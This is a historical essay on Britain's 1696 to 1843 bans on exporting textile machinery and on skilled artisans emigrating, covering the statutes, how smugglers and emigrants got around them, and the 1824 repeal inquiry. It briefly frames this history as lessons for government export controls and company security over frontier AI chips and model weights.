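# Historical bans on skilled emigration and machinery export, and their lessons for containing frontier AI

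## What did Britain forbid, and what is being compared with it?

From 1696 to 1843, British law prohibited the export of certain textile machines. From 1718 to 1824, it also punished skilled workers who took their trades to foreign countries, and anyone who recruited them to go. Parliament widened these laws as the cotton industry grew, then repealed them. By 1843, France, Belgium and Switzerland had large machine-making works of their own.

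Britain's bans are relevant to current arguments about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments restrict exports of the chips these models need, AI companies guard the files that contain the models, and the movement of AI researchers has become a national policy issue. A comparison has to start with the wording of the British laws, which were narrower and odder than a general ban on machinery exports and skilled emigration.

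### What the machines did

To make cloth from cotton, wool or flax, someone has to comb the tangled fibres until they lie roughly parallel (carding), draw them out and twist them into yarn (spinning), and interlace the yarn (weaving). Until the 1760s British families did most of this at home with hand tools. The carder pulled fibre between two cards, which were brushes with wire teeth. The spinner made one thread at a time on a wheel. The weaver stretched lengthwise threads (the warp) on a loom and used a shuttle to pass a crosswise thread (the weft) over and under them.

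Spinning limited how much cloth weavers could make. In linen, at least three or four spinners were needed to keep one weaver in constant work, and more than four-fifths of the labour in a piece of cloth went into the yarn, according to Adam Smith's *Of Systems of Political Economy*, the fourth book of *The Wealth of Nations*. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 worsened the shortage of yarn by letting a weaver work about twice as fast.

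James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, of 1764, let one worker drive eight spindles by turning a wheel, and later versions drove many more. Richard Arkwright's water frame, which he patented in 1769, also replaced the spinner's fingers. It passed the fibre through pairs of rollers, each turning faster than the pair before, so that the fibre was stretched before a spindle twisted it. A water wheel drove the machine, and the yarn was strong enough to serve as warp. Machines of this type are called spinning frames. Samuel Crompton's mule, of 1779, combined the two designs. Rollers fed out the fibre while spindles on a moving carriage backed away from them, stretching and twisting the thread at once. The mule made yarn so fine that by the end of the century British muslin could compete in quality with India's.

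Machines also took over carding and weaving. The carding machine wrapped the wire teeth of the hand cards around a turning cylinder, which combed the fibres continuously. The power loom, which Edmund Cartwright first patented in 1785, used water or steam to raise the warp threads, throw the shuttle and press each new weft thread into place. It spread slowly, and many weavers still worked at home in the 1820s, when mills already spun Britain's cotton.

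The legal history begins with the stocking frame, a much older machine than any of these. Invented in England in 1589, it knitted a whole row of loops at once, while a hand knitter makes one loop at a time.

### Why Parliament wanted to keep them

A country with such machines could sell yarn, cloth and stockings at prices that hand workers elsewhere could not match. That advantage mattered a great deal under mercantilism, the doctrine that a nation grows rich by selling more abroad than it buys. Mercantilist governments normally encouraged exports, but Smith explained that they held back raw materials and what he called the instruments of trade because they hoped to let their own workmen undersell all others in foreign markets. They gave up exporting a few things "of no great price" in order to export far more finished goods.

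The arithmetic was reasonable, and William Gladstone, the minister who carried the repeal of 1843, accepted it as far as it went. In the debate that Hansard's *House Of Commons* records for 10 August 1843, he granted that Britain's trade in machinery was small compared with its trade in manufactures, and that nobody should sacrifice the larger trade to the smaller. Some opponents of repeal had put the value of the machinery at no more than 5 per cent of the value of the goods it made. If withholding the machines kept foreign competitors out of the cloth market, the ban was worth the lost machine sales.

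A ban's success therefore depended on whether foreigners could manage without what it withheld. Smith doubted that the people who advised Parliament on this question were honest. His main example was wool, where the bans were older and far harsher. A statute of Elizabeth I punished the export of live sheep with a year in prison and the loss of the left hand, and a second offence with death. Smith thought it was meant to stop foreigners from breeding English sheep. The woollen manufacturers had justified such restrictions by insisting that nobody could make fine cloth without English wool. Smith called this perfectly false, since fine cloth used Spanish wool and English wool spoiled it. Meanwhile, the export ban lowered the price that English farmers got for their wool, which benefited the manufacturers who bought it. Smith opposed the whole system, but the conflict of interest he described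 was real. It also applied to machinery, because the spinners who wanted to stop the export of spinning machines were the machine-makers' customers.

In the first machinery law, the *Taxation (No. 4) Act 1695*, which took effect in May 1696, Parliament opened the section on stocking frames by praising a "usefull and profitable Invention or Mystery" that supplied the home market, earned customs revenue and increased exports. It then complained that some owners had lately shipped frames abroad, and that foreigners were now making goods "heretofore made in this Kingdome onely", to the ruin of many families. Gladstone read this preamble to the Commons a century and a half later and said the word "mystery" showed that Parliament in 1696 had thought of machine-making as "a kind of secret", which Britain could keep if it took the necessary precautions. He was stretching the word a little, since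 "mystery" was then an ordinary name for a craft or trade, the kind apprentices bound themselves to learn. But the preamble as a whole supports his reading, because it describes a national monopoly that existed until people began to carry the frames away, and assumes that stopping the export of frames would protect what remained of it.

### The statutes

The terms of the laws survive in the act of 1696 and in an official summary of later acts. The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, printed a summary of the acts of 1718 and 1750 for people who might not know the penalties. Luddite Bicentenary's *12th April 1814* (2014) reproduces a later printing, which also covers four acts passed between 1774 and 1786. Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977), the standard study of how the government administered the bans, lists the remaining statutes. Reference works often date these laws by the parliamentary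 session, so the act of 1696 appears under 1695 and the act of 1750 under 1749.

| Year | Who was liable | What the law covered | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | Exporters | Stocking frames and their parts | Loss of the goods and £40 for each frame or part |
| 1718 | Recruiters | Enticing an artisan to a foreign country | Up to £100 and three months in prison; for a repeat, a fine at the court's discretion and twelve months |
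| 1718 | Artisans | Practising or teaching a trade abroad and ignoring an official warning to return | Loss of property in Britain, of the right to inherit, and of the Crown's protection |
| 1750 | Recruiters | Enticing an artisan out of Great Britain or Ireland | £500 per artisan and twelve months in prison; for a repeat, £1,000 per artisan and two years |
| 1750 | Exporters | Tools for the wool and silk trades | Loss of the tools and £200 |
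| 1774 to 1786 | Exporters, and anyone holding the goods with intent to export | Machines, tools, parts, models and plans for cotton, linen, iron and steel | As for wool and silk tools |
| 1799 | Recruiters | Enticing colliers (coal miners) to emigrate | As for other artisans |

The act of 1696 covered only objects, and only when they were being loaded. It relied on private informers, who received half of the £40 penalty if they reported the offender and sued. The other half went to the king.

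Britain began restricting the emigration of skilled workers in 1718, with an act against what its title called "seducing" artificers, the period's word for artisans. This report calls the offence enticement, meaning recruiting a skilled worker to leave for a foreign country. The act named clockmakers, watchmakers and workers in wool, iron, steel, brass and other metals, but it also covered every other artificer of Great Britain. Recruiting was a crime as soon as it happened, whereas an artisan abroad faced the heaviest penalties only after refusing to come home. The artisan had six months to return and settle in Britain after a warning from a British ambassador, minister or consul, a secretary of state, or someone acting under a diplomat's authority. Anyone who stayed away forfeited all land and goods in the kingdom, could receive no legacy, and became an alien in law.

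The same act let magistrates step in before an artisan left. If one witness swore that an artisan had contracted to go abroad or was preparing to leave, a justice of the peace could send him to the next criminal court. If the court convicted him, it could demand security that he would not leave the king's dominions and imprison him until he gave it. This was a strong power on paper. The penalties for artisans already abroad were weaker than they look, because disinheritance and confiscation meant little to people who neither owned property nor expected to. A journeyman with no land and no rich relations who ignored the consul lost little except the chance to come home as a British subject.

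Parliament seems to have concluded by 1750 that the recruiter was the better target. It raised his fine for a first offence from a maximum of £100 to a fixed £500 for each worker he recruited, and extended the law to Ireland. It did not change the artisan's penalties. At the time, £50 a year was good pay for a skilled worker, so a recruiter who took three men abroad risked £1,500 in fines, or thirty years of that pay.

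The 1750 act also began a long series of bans on exporting textile tools, and it made people at each stage of shipment liable. A captain who knowingly allowed prohibited tools aboard his ship owed £100, and a naval captain also lost his command and could never serve the Crown again. A customs officer who knowingly cleared the tools owed £100 and permanently lost his post. Officers also had an incentive to search for the tools, because an officer who seized them kept half the proceeds when the Crown sold them at public auction.

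These laws did not yet cover cotton machinery, which hardly existed in 1750. An act of 1774, five years after Arkwright's patent, extended the ban to the tools of the cotton and linen trades, and another act followed in 1781. In 1782 Parliament added restrictions on calico printing, the decorating of cotton cloth, that covered both workers and equipment. By 1786, according to the official notice summarising the law, the ban covered any machine, engine, tool, press, paper or implement for making cotton, iron or steel goods, as well as any part, model or plan of one. The version printed in the Gazette in 1791 also names linen. The older acts had made it an offence to put tools on a ship, but now possessing them with intent to export them was also an offence.

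Parliament extended the machinery ban to iron and steel in 1785. This extension was temporary at first. Parliament renewed it in 1787 through *27 George 3 c.36* and several times after that, then made it permanent in 1795. Jeremy records that in 1786 Parliament also banned the export of equipment used by papermakers, glassmakers, potters and leather workers. The Irish Parliament passed a similar law in 1785 against both enticement and the export of tools. The 1799 act on colliers, the last major extension to workers, applied the same legal restrictions to recruiting coal miners as to recruiting manufacturing workers.

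Britain's bans depended on the destination as much as on the trade or tool involved. The laws on people, from 1718 onwards, forbade moves to foreign countries outside the Crown's dominions. A weaver who sailed from Liverpool to Philadelphia in 1770 broke no law, because Philadelphia was within those dominions. After Britain recognised American independence in 1783, the acts forbade making the same voyage to work as a weaver. At first, tools could also go to any British possession, under the act of 1750. According to the official summary, the later acts allowed shipment only to ports in Great Britain and Ireland, which excluded the colonies while they were still British. Parliament soon made an exception for wool cards, which an act of 1775 let exporters send to the American colonies again (American Revolution Institute, *An act to repeal so much of an act*).

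Britain repealed its ban on skilled emigration before its ban on machinery exports. A select committee of the House of Commons examined the laws on emigration, machinery and trade unions in 1824, and reported in May that the emigration laws were bad policy. The bills that followed passed the Commons almost without opposition, as Mark Philips, a member for Manchester, recalled in the 1841 debate in UK Parliament's *exportation of machinery*. The committee asked for more time to consider machinery, and in 1825 it recommended that the government go on permitting exports case by case, at its discretion. The customs act of 1833, which took effect on 1 September that year, contained the last general statement of the machinery ban and included a schedule of prohibited tools and utensils.

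Philips described the rules as they stood in 1841. Artisans could go wherever they liked. Manufacturers could freely export steam engines, millwork (the shafts and gearing that carried power through a factory) and many kinds of tools. They could also export the machines that prepared cotton, wool, silk and flax for spinning if they had a licence from the Board of Trade, the department responsible for commerce. Exporting machines for the later stages of spinning was still prohibited. Parliament abolished the remaining restrictions in 1843.

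### People, equipment and recorded information

For nineteen years, a mechanic who knew how to build a spinning machine could lawfully leave Britain, but the machine itself could not. William Huskisson, who ran the Board of Trade in 1825, said he could not see why the two should be treated differently. Gladstone argued in 1843 that if Parliament meant to stop foreigners from building machinery, it ought to stop artisans from emigrating too, since foreign machine-makers "could do nothing" without them. He was exaggerating to make his case, but both men had noticed that a technology can leave a country with skilled workers as well as in machines.

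Technical knowledge can leave a country through people, equipment or recorded information. People take their knowledge and manual skills with them. A competent mechanic can use a machine, take it apart and copy it. Drawings, models, manuals and patents record the knowledge for others to follow. British laws restricted equipment from 1696, people from 1718, and plans and models from some time between 1774 and 1786. They covered all three only from then until 1824, about forty of the 147 years that the laws lasted.

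The carriers differ in the kind of knowledge they move. Codified knowledge is recorded in drawings, patents, manuals, code or files, so others can copy it without its author. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. On early spinning mules, for instance, the spinner pushed the carriage back by hand after each stretch while controlling how the yarn wound, and he learned the right pace by doing it. A drawing of the carriage and rollers could not teach a new spinner that skill.

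Most transfers used several carriers at once. Philips described an English inventor who took a machine whose export was prohibited, patented it on the Continent and sold the rights there. The inventor gave the buyer drawings and the knowledge needed to build the machine, and very probably also had to supply a working model, which could only be smuggled out of England. The rest of the transaction was legal in 1841.

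Frontier AI has a counterpart to each carrier. The people are the researchers and engineers who design and train the models. Some of their knowledge is codified in papers and code, including algorithms, which are the step-by-step methods by which a model learns and runs. They also have tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which experiments are worth the money or why a training run has started to go wrong.

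The equipment is mainly the specialised chips that supply compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models. Chipmaking equipment is used to manufacture these chips, much as machine tools such as lathes and planing machines were used to make spinning frames.

The recorded information includes the algorithms and the model weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. Weights have no close counterpart in the textile story. They are as easy to copy as any other file, and someone who copies them has the trained model and needs only suitable software and enough chips to run it, whereas someone who obtained a smuggled drawing of a mule still had to build the machine.

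## Did the emigration ban keep skilled workers at home?

Between 1718 and 1824 the ban worked better against recruiters than against artisans. Some recruiters went to trial and others lived in fear of arrest. A skilled worker determined to leave could usually get away, and by the 1820s even mill owners who supported the ban admitted this. It is much harder to know how many more would have left without the ban.

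### From the workshop to the port

Enforcement had to begin inland, where the recruiters worked. Witnesses in 1824 described French manufacturers and their agents crossing to England, visiting workshops and offering high wages. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, thinks they probably came at meal times or closing time. This is plausible because most mill owners kept strangers out, locked the entrances during working hours and swore their workers to secrecy, according to Garmon, in *Economic Independence and the Encouragement of Manufactures*. Recruiters could still talk to workers in the street, so the government depended on people who heard about an offer and volunteered the information, such as informers, employers and local societies of manufacturers.

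The Board of Trade coordinated the response with the Privy Council, the Crown's formal body of advisers. A Manchester society that preceded the town's Chamber of Commerce was one of the groups in the Board minutes that Jeremy used. Six government departments shared responsibility for the restrictions, and Garmon notes that they often disagreed about who counted as an artisan, a manufacturer or a mechanic.

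Port officers could stop a ship and search it for suspected emigrants, which gave them a chance to catch artisans who had not been stopped at home. In 1795, during the war with France, Parliament barred foreign ships from sailing until a port officer had a detailed list of the passengers and their occupations. At first officers applied this rule so strictly that few foreign ships got clearance. An act of 1803 limited how many emigrants each ship could carry, whatever their trade. Officials also considered a passport system to identify people who were legally forbidden to leave.

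The passenger lists had an obvious weakness because men stated their own occupations. Bensimon (2023), in *Artisans Abroad*, a history of British workers on the Continent, stresses how hard it was to tell a skilled artisan from an unskilled labourer in a crowded port. A spinner showed no visible sign of his skill and did not need to bring tools. Many emigrants used false names and carried only their indentures, the papers that recorded their apprenticeship. They risked being searched with these papers because an employer abroad would want to see them.

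James Dunlop, a Glasgow mill owner, told the Select Committee on Artizans and Machinery in April 1824 that he had met his own former workers in America, and that they had passed the custom-house by pretending to be farmers or labourers. Dunlop spoke for a meeting of master spinners in Renfrewshire who wanted artisans kept in the country. He proposed that nobody be allowed to leave without a certificate, signed by several justices of the peace, that he was not an artisan and did not know how to build any kind of machinery. This would have moved the decision from a customs officer who had never met the man to magistrates nearer his home. It would also have required every emigrant to prove that he lacked these skills.

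The port officers' other safeguard was an oath, which stopped only people who were unwilling to lie. Samuel Mearbeck, who had left England with his cutlery tools, wrote to his mother from Boston on 1 January 1817 that American customs officers had asked how he got away if he did not take a false oath. He replied with a line he credited to the satirist Samuel Butler, that "He that imposes an oath makes it, not he who for convenience takes it." Jeremy, who prints the letter in a footnote, adds that few such cases are documented, as one would expect when people who lied successfully had reason to keep quiet. Huskisson, of the Board of Trade, told the Commons on 12 February 1824 that the law had "led to nothing else but perjury", because anyone willing to swear the custom-house oath could go abroad (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*).

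English artisans could also leave through Ireland. They could legally move there because it was within the Crown's dominions, and then look for a ship to America. About 100,000 people left Ulster for the United States between 1783 and 1812, more than 3,000 a year, so a few English spinners among them would have been hard to notice. Garmon blames this emigration on inconsistent regulation and says that many of the emigrants were skilled textile workers. But the figure covers emigrants of every kind, and most of them may have been people the acts were never meant to keep at home.

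### Consuls and courts

Once an artisan was abroad, British law could reach him only through a diplomat's formal warning to come home. Parliament passed the act of 1718 after John Law, a Scottish financier in France, recruited 200 to 300 people from Britain, including wives and apprentices. At first, diplomats' warnings succeeded in bringing artisans home, and the government helped the men and their families return because they had left before any law forbade it. Later emigrants left after the ban took effect, and many of them lived across the Atlantic.

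Phineas Bond, a Philadelphia lawyer who had sided with Britain in the American Revolution, was the official best placed to watch skilled emigrants in the middle states. During his exile in England, he became one of the most trusted attorneys of the merchants to whom Americans owed money, according to Neel's biography, *Phineas Bond* (1968). He returned in November 1786 as British consul. Congress recognised him the following May, and he served until 1811, with responsibility for New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Maryland, according to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 19*.

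Bond reported to London on emigrants and machines, and he had much to watch in his own city, Philadelphia. In August 1787, three months after Bond's recognition, the merchant Tench Coxe addressed the first meeting of a Pennsylvania society for encouraging manufactures. Coxe wanted rewards, including land grants, for anyone who introduced a new technology, foreign or American. Philadelphia also had a spinning mule that someone had sent from England in 1783. Jeremy relates that Joseph Hague, a local mechanic, tried to assemble it and failed. Hague had sailed from Liverpool in 1774, when the voyage was still legal, and had built the first spinning jenny known in Philadelphia. But he had left England five years before Crompton invented the mule, so he had not learned to build one there, and the city needed a more recent emigrant to assemble it.

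A British consul could do little to keep skilled workers out of America. Bond had no power to arrest anyone in Pennsylvania, and by the time his letters reached London, weeks later, the people he reported were already in America. He could issue the official warning, but a man who meant to stay and owned nothing in Britain could ignore it.

British courts could punish a recruiter far more severely if someone caught him before he left. In the best-known case, Lieven Bauwens, a French businessman and engineer, stood trial with his British associates in 1798 and 1799 for industrial espionage and enticing workers to France. Prosecutors accused them of telling the workers they were going to Hamburg. The acts also banned recruiting workers for Hamburg, so even the false offer was illegal, but Britain was not at war with Hamburg. The judge told the court that if an enemy took away the country's manufactures,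 all was over.

Such trials seem to have been rare. Jeremy's note on prosecutions, in a study that begins in 1780, lists three entries in the minutes of the Privy Council and the Board of Trade, along with a page of the 1824 evidence. This is a weak basis for a count, because one entry may cover several cases and officials in London might never have heard of a trial in a local court. Bensimon points out that no historian has systematically studied how the acts were applied. John Harris, the leading historian of industrial espionage between Britain and France, denied that the acts were a dead letter. He found that several French agents were very worried about being caught, and that in some cases the authorities arrested their relatives or the workers they had recruited.

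Bensimon, summarising Jeremy's research, says that the Board of Trade made limited attempts to enforce the ban until about 1807 and then gave up blocking the emigration of artisans. When unemployed arms workers in Birmingham wanted to take their tools to America in 1812, the Board of Trade tried to address their reason for leaving by suggesting that the Board of Ordnance, which supplied the army and navy with weapons, find them work. The law remained as harsh as ever, and during the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States an emigrating manufacturer could even face trial for treason.

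### How many left?

Nobody counted the artisans leaving Britain, and any lists of emigrants are unreliable because some artisans lied to customs officers. Historians have therefore worked mainly from records in the countries where the artisans settled. Harris traced about 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers who moved to France between 1710 and 1800, or about eleven a year. Xavier Linant de Bellefonds had earlier estimated 400 technicians and 1,000 workers between 1715 and 1815. The two figures agree reasonably well, but Harris's is a minimum because he could count only people who left some trace.

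In 1824 a witness named Alexander gave the select committee a far larger number: 16,000 workers had gone to France in 1822 and 1823 alone. He admitted that he had this second-hand. Charles Ross, a Tory member of the committee, replied in a review the next year that there were only 1,300 or 1,400 in all, based on information from the French police. Ross was probably close to the truth. Some witnesses had claimed that a large ironworks at Charenton, near Paris, employed between 500 and 1,200 English workers. Ross put the number at 250, and Bensimon gives the actual figure for 1824 as 248. Bensimon also estimates, very roughly, that 15,000 to 20,000 British workers went to France between 1815 and 1870, which makes 16,000 in two years hard to believe.

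Even the smaller number suggests that the ban worked poorly. If Ross was right, France had more British workers at one time in the early 1820s than Harris could trace for the whole eighteenth century, and all those who had arrived since the peace of 1815 had come while the ban was in force. The comparison is not exact, because the police could count workers directly, while Harris had to find their names in archives.

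For the United States, the most useful evidence comes from the War of 1812, when American marshals registered British subjects as enemy aliens. *Transatlantic industrial revolution* (Jeremy, 1981) tabulates the textile workers among them by trade. The registers are better evidence of occupation than British passenger lists, because a weaver had good reason to call himself a farmer when leaving Liverpool but little reason to do so in front of an American marshal. They are an incomplete count of emigrants because they omit anyone who had died, gone home or become an American citizen. They may also include people who had emigrated legally, such as labourers who took up weaving after they arrived.

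Totals of this kind don't measure the emigrants' skills. Dunlop visited cotton mills in six American states before his return in 1822 and found that very few of the spinners had come from Britain. Most were Americans, whom he thought active but less skilled. The turners and other metalworkers who made the iron parts of the machines were British, and he believed that Scotsmen had built most of the machinery. A count of emigrants gives a spinner and a machine-builder equal weight, although the machine-builder could equip a mill where hundreds of local people learned to spin.

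### What the 1824 committee found

Joseph Hume, a Radical member of Parliament, moved for the inquiry in February 1824. He objected to the ban mainly because it was unequal. A gentleman could take his whole fortune to France and spend it there, while a poor man, whose only wealth was his skill, could not take that skill to the best market. A magistrate could imprison him on another man's word that he meant to leave. Hume also said the state was inconsistent, since it was already sending what he called the "redundant population" to the Cape and to America.

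Dunlop supported the ban, but he was himself an example of the inequality. After years of violent disputes with his spinners, he had sent a son to America to find a place where the family could live in quiet. The son bought one mill there and built another. The ban on skilled emigration did not stop a mill owner from moving his capital to a competitor country.

The committee reported on 21 May, and Hansard prints its four resolutions on artisans. It found that many "able and intelligent" artisans had gone to work abroad despite the laws, and that it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, for any law to stop those who were determined to go. Workers did not clearly understand the penalties, it found, but thought the laws unfair and oppressive because every other class could leave with its capital. It also found that many artisans had stayed abroad because they wrongly believed that they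 had broken the law by leaving and would be punished. It called the laws unjust and unwise and recommended their full repeal, so that artisans could leave and return as they pleased.

These conclusions suited Hume, the committee's chairman, who had already told the Commons in February that Parliament should repeal every law restricting a man's free use of his labour, unless the safety of the state was at stake. But the witnesses on the other side agreed with him that the existing laws did not keep artisans in the country, which was why Dunlop's fellow masters asked for a new one.

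The finding about artisans who stayed abroad is the strongest evidence against the ban, because it means the law was keeping skilled workers out. Few emigrants knew that the heaviest penalties applied only after an official warning, so the threat frightened people who had never received one. Huskisson had made a similar point in February. He knew of many factories in France where the masters and workers were British, and he said many of these people would have come back when trade was bad if they had not thought themselves outlaws.

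Fear of the law was probably only part of the reason emigrants stayed abroad. Witnesses said French employers held British workers through contracts, debts and a passport system that the employers ran with the police. Achille Dufaud, whose father managed an ironworks at Fourchambault in central France, wrote in 1823 that the English workers there could not escape because they depended on the firm. Some emigrants also travelled back and forth without much trouble. According to Jeremy, French employers sent some of their British workers home to get the latest machines and recruit more artisans, and these men evidently thought the risk was worth taking.

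Parliament repealed the emigration ban in June 1824, together with the Combination Laws, which had made it a crime for workers to organise for higher wages. Hume had first planned to inquire only into emigration and machinery, but added the Combination Laws at the request of other members. The older economic history *The Industrial Revolution* portrays Huskisson and other followers of Adam Smith as ready to repeal the emigration acts but far from certain about repealing the Combination Laws. According to an introductory note to the Marxists Internet Archive's *Resolutions of the Select Committee of the House of Commons*, the Radicals Hume and Francis Place used the emigration inquiry to get both sets of laws repealed.

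The emigration ban and the Combination Laws were open to the same objections. Both limited a worker's freedom to seek the best price for his labour, and both burdened workers more than employers. The committee heard of masters who had combined to lower wages, but of no court that had punished them for it. Workers also kept forming unions despite the law, just as artisans kept emigrating. Dunlop's colleagues saw no benefit in the Combination Laws and did not object to their repeal, but they argued unsuccessfully for a stronger emigration ban.

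### The workers who stayed

All this evidence comes from people who left or from those who tried to stop them. An artisan who considered moving to Philadelphia but stayed in Stockport after hearing about the prison sentence would not appear in any register. The committee found that no law could stop workers who were determined to emigrate, but that leaves open how many others the ban deterred.

There is some direct evidence that the law deterred people. In July 1790 an anonymous stocking-maker in Glasgow wrote to Alexander Hamilton, the American treasury secretary, urging him to have Congress or private societies pay bounties to emigrating hosiers. In the letter, which Garmon quotes, he explained that the high cost of the journey and the risk of imprisonment kept hosiers from going without help. He wanted the bounty and so had reason to play up the obstacles, but he evidently expected Hamilton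 to find the danger believable. The worried French agents in Harris's research are further evidence of deterrence. If fear kept a recruiter at home or slowed his work, several artisans may never have received an offer.

The repeal of the ban in 1824 offers a rough test, because more workers should have left afterwards if the ban had been holding them back. At the Charenton ironworks, the number of British workers rose from 248 that year to a reported 350 by October 1825. Bensimon's very approximate estimate is that 10,000 British workers spent time in France in the 1840s, several times the number Ross had found. But much else had changed. The ironworks was growing and also employed 350 French workers, and several thousand of the later migrants came to build railways, an industry that barely existed in 1824. Lacemakers from Nottingham had begun moving to Calais in 1816, eight years before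 repeal. They wanted to sell in France without paying its tariff of 30 per cent or more, and others followed when wages fell at home after 1823.

Many workers also had good reasons to stay that had nothing to do with the law. The economist John Ramsay McCulloch, who called for repeal in January 1824, argued that low wages on the Continent, strange customs and above all a foreign language would keep most artisans at home even without the ban. Dufaud's experience at Fourchambault supports this argument, at least for ironworkers. The firm paid its British workers far more than they would have earned in Wales, but Dufaud still complained in 1823 that the best men stayed there and France got the rejects.

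## Did the export ban keep machinery at home?

Customs officials found the ban on machinery exports no easier to enforce than the ban on skilled emigration, even though a spinning frame was bulky, easy to recognise and slow to load, while an emigrating spinner could tell them he was a farmer. One official, a Mr Deane, told the 1824 inquiry that exporters evaded the law in countless cases, and in 1841 he said that his opinion had not changed. By then a foreign manufacturer could get almost any English textile machine through smugglers, at a higher price than an English mill owner paid.

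Most of the detailed evidence dates from the ban's last two decades, and much of it comes from people who wanted repeal. It is much less informative about the years when Arkwright's and Crompton's machines were new. Even Gladstone conceded, in a debate on 10 August 1843 reported in Hansard, that experience had for some time seemed to confirm Britain's monopoly.

### How the machines left

The simplest way to evade the ban was to take the machine apart. Lord Dalhousie, who presented the repeal to the House of Lords in August 1843, said that exporters sent machines out in pieces. No single piece was prohibited, even when the customs officer could see what it belonged to. According to Hansard, a witness asked about this method had boasted that he could export Edinburgh Castle this way.

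The acts of the 1780s covered parts as well as whole machines, but by the 1820s few people seem to have been sure what the law said. Edward Littleton, a Staffordshire member who spoke for the manufacturers, told the Commons in 1826 that many doubted whether the law stopped people from exporting a banned machine in parts. In the debate of February 1841, two members who both supported an inquiry contradicted each other about models. Philips said an inventor could get a model machine to the Continent only by smuggling it, while a Mr Walker said the law allowed the export of models of every kind.

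Seizing part of a machine did little good. Gladstone explained that the seized parts were worthless without the rest, so either nobody wanted them or the original owner bought them back for a nominal sum and exported them after all. The old acts had promised an officer half the auction price of whatever he seized, so he gained little from searching a cargo when the parts sold for a nominal sum.

Exporters also lied about their cargo. Philips knew of a man who openly boasted of shipping 500 "spiral cutters", blades for shearing the surface of woollen cloth smooth, by declaring them as "chaff cutters", farm tools for chopping straw. An officer needed some knowledge of cloth finishing to spot the lie. Hume had already reported in February 1825, citing customs officers' own evidence, that they found it very hard to tell prohibited machinery from permitted machinery (Hansard).

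Gladstone listed the coasting trade, the shipping of goods between British ports, among the exporters' best opportunities to evade the ban. He did not describe the method, but exporters probably declared a domestic port and then shipped the machinery abroad. The acts allowed machinery to travel by sea within Great Britain and Ireland, and an officer who cleared a cargo for Belfast could not check that it landed there.

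He also gave a more general reason why customs officers did badly at this task. Officers can still seize a smuggled import after it has passed the port, but they cannot seize a smuggled export once it has left the country. Britain taxed few exports, so it did not have the staff to open every outgoing parcel, and Gladstone thought that the country would never pay for them.

Some people smuggled machinery for a living. In 1840 a witness told a committee chaired by James Emerson Tennent, the member for Belfast, that smuggling was his profession, and set out his terms. A company at Cambrai, in northern France, undertook to deliver any English machine to the Continent for a fixed extra charge. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short online summary of Jeremy's research, adds that shippers could buy insurance against discovery. Hume said that France charged a 35 per cent duty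 on legally exported English machinery, but readily admitted a machine if the importer swore that it had been smuggled.

### What smuggling cost

The best evidence of how well the ban worked is the smuggling premium, which is the extra amount smugglers charged to get an item past the ban, as a percentage of its price. If officers had caught most shipments, smugglers would have had to charge enough to cover their losses, and few buyers would have paid. Several people quoted figures for the premium in the debates of 1841 and 1843.

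| Source of the figure | Premium | View of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of machine-makers, 1841 | 40 to 50 per cent for bulky machinery, 10 to 25 for small, 25 on average for a whole cotton mill | Wanted repeal |
| Charles Villiers, on the Cambrai company, 1841 | 25 per cent for any machinery | Wanted repeal |
| Charles Hindley, 1841 | 25 per cent | Opposed repeal |
| Tennent, 1841 | 50 to 75 per cent | Undecided |
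| Gladstone, 1843, on the period before foreigners built their own | 50 per cent | Wanted repeal |

Philips read out the machine-makers' figures from a pamphlet they had just published, and Hansard prints them with his speech. The makers had reason to present the ban as useless, and a low premium suited that argument. But Hindley, who sat for the spinning town of Ashton, also said that foreigners paid 25 per cent more, and he used the figure to argue the opposite, asking why Britain should give up an advantage of that size. Since both sides used the same figure, it is probably about right for ordinary cotton machinery.

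Tennent's higher range is harder to interpret. He may have had flax machinery in mind, which the government guarded longest, since his main example of foreign costs was a linen mill at Ghent. He reasonably inferred from the premium that English machines were much better than those continental buyers could get at home.

Hindley used the example of a mill whose machinery cost £60,000. A premium of 25 per cent on that sum was £15,000, which would have been a burden for a new firm. But the firm paid it only once, for machines that would run for years, and a rich manufacturer or one with government support could afford it.

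Nobody knew how much machinery was smuggled out. In 1843 one member of Parliament who supported repeal put the past year's exports through the custom-house at £500,000 and guessed that smugglers had taken out twice as much. James Morrison, another supporter of repeal, had said in 1841 that he knew of extensive smuggling into France a few years earlier but doubted that it continued. If he was right, the smuggling had declined because the French now made their own machines.

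### Licences and the rule of thumb

From 1825 the government ran the ban largely by licensing exports that were otherwise prohibited. The practice began before anyone had clearly authorised it. Huskisson admitted in February 1825 that he had been allowing the export of hydraulic presses and some other machines, a discretion that was "perhaps not strictly legal". Hume complained in June that the Board of Trade's licences were contrary to law, though he wanted Parliament to legalise the exports rather than stop them.

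At the end of that month, the select committee recommended that case-by-case permission should continue. Huskisson had told the Commons two weeks earlier that this would be "a most invidious task", and that applications would flood a department that had enough to do and could not judge many of them (Hansard). Alexander Baring, the banker, was more hopeful. He suggested adding people who understood machinery to the Board, and expected that its decisions would soon provide precedents to guide everyone.

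Huskisson tried to supply a principle himself. Hansard reports that in December 1826 he told the Commons he allowed the export of machines that were very bulky and contained a great deal of raw material, but refused modern ones that used little material and depended mainly on the ingenuity of the mechanism. The thinking seems to have been that foreigners who bought the heavy machines were mostly getting British iron, and that exporting the smaller ones would give away the design.

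This made some sense as a way to separate valuable technology from the rest, but it was poorly suited to what customs officers could enforce. On the machine-makers' figures, smuggling a small machine cost 10 to 25 per cent and smuggling a bulky one cost 40 to 50. Huskisson's rule therefore restricted the machines that were cheapest to smuggle, while allowing out the ones that were hardest to hide. He may have seen that this was absurd. A former colleague recalled a meeting at which Huskisson held up a small piece of machinery to a deputation of manufacturers and asked whether the prosperity of the country's trade really depended on keeping "this thing" from leaving. The Spectator's *Export of Machinery*, a May 1841 article in favour of repeal, printed the story.

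The rule was also based on the assumption that heavy machines were simple, which became less true every year. Tennent had heard that in practice the Board passed any machine driven by a screw an inch and a half in diameter. He said an ingenious mechanism could get through if it was heavy enough.

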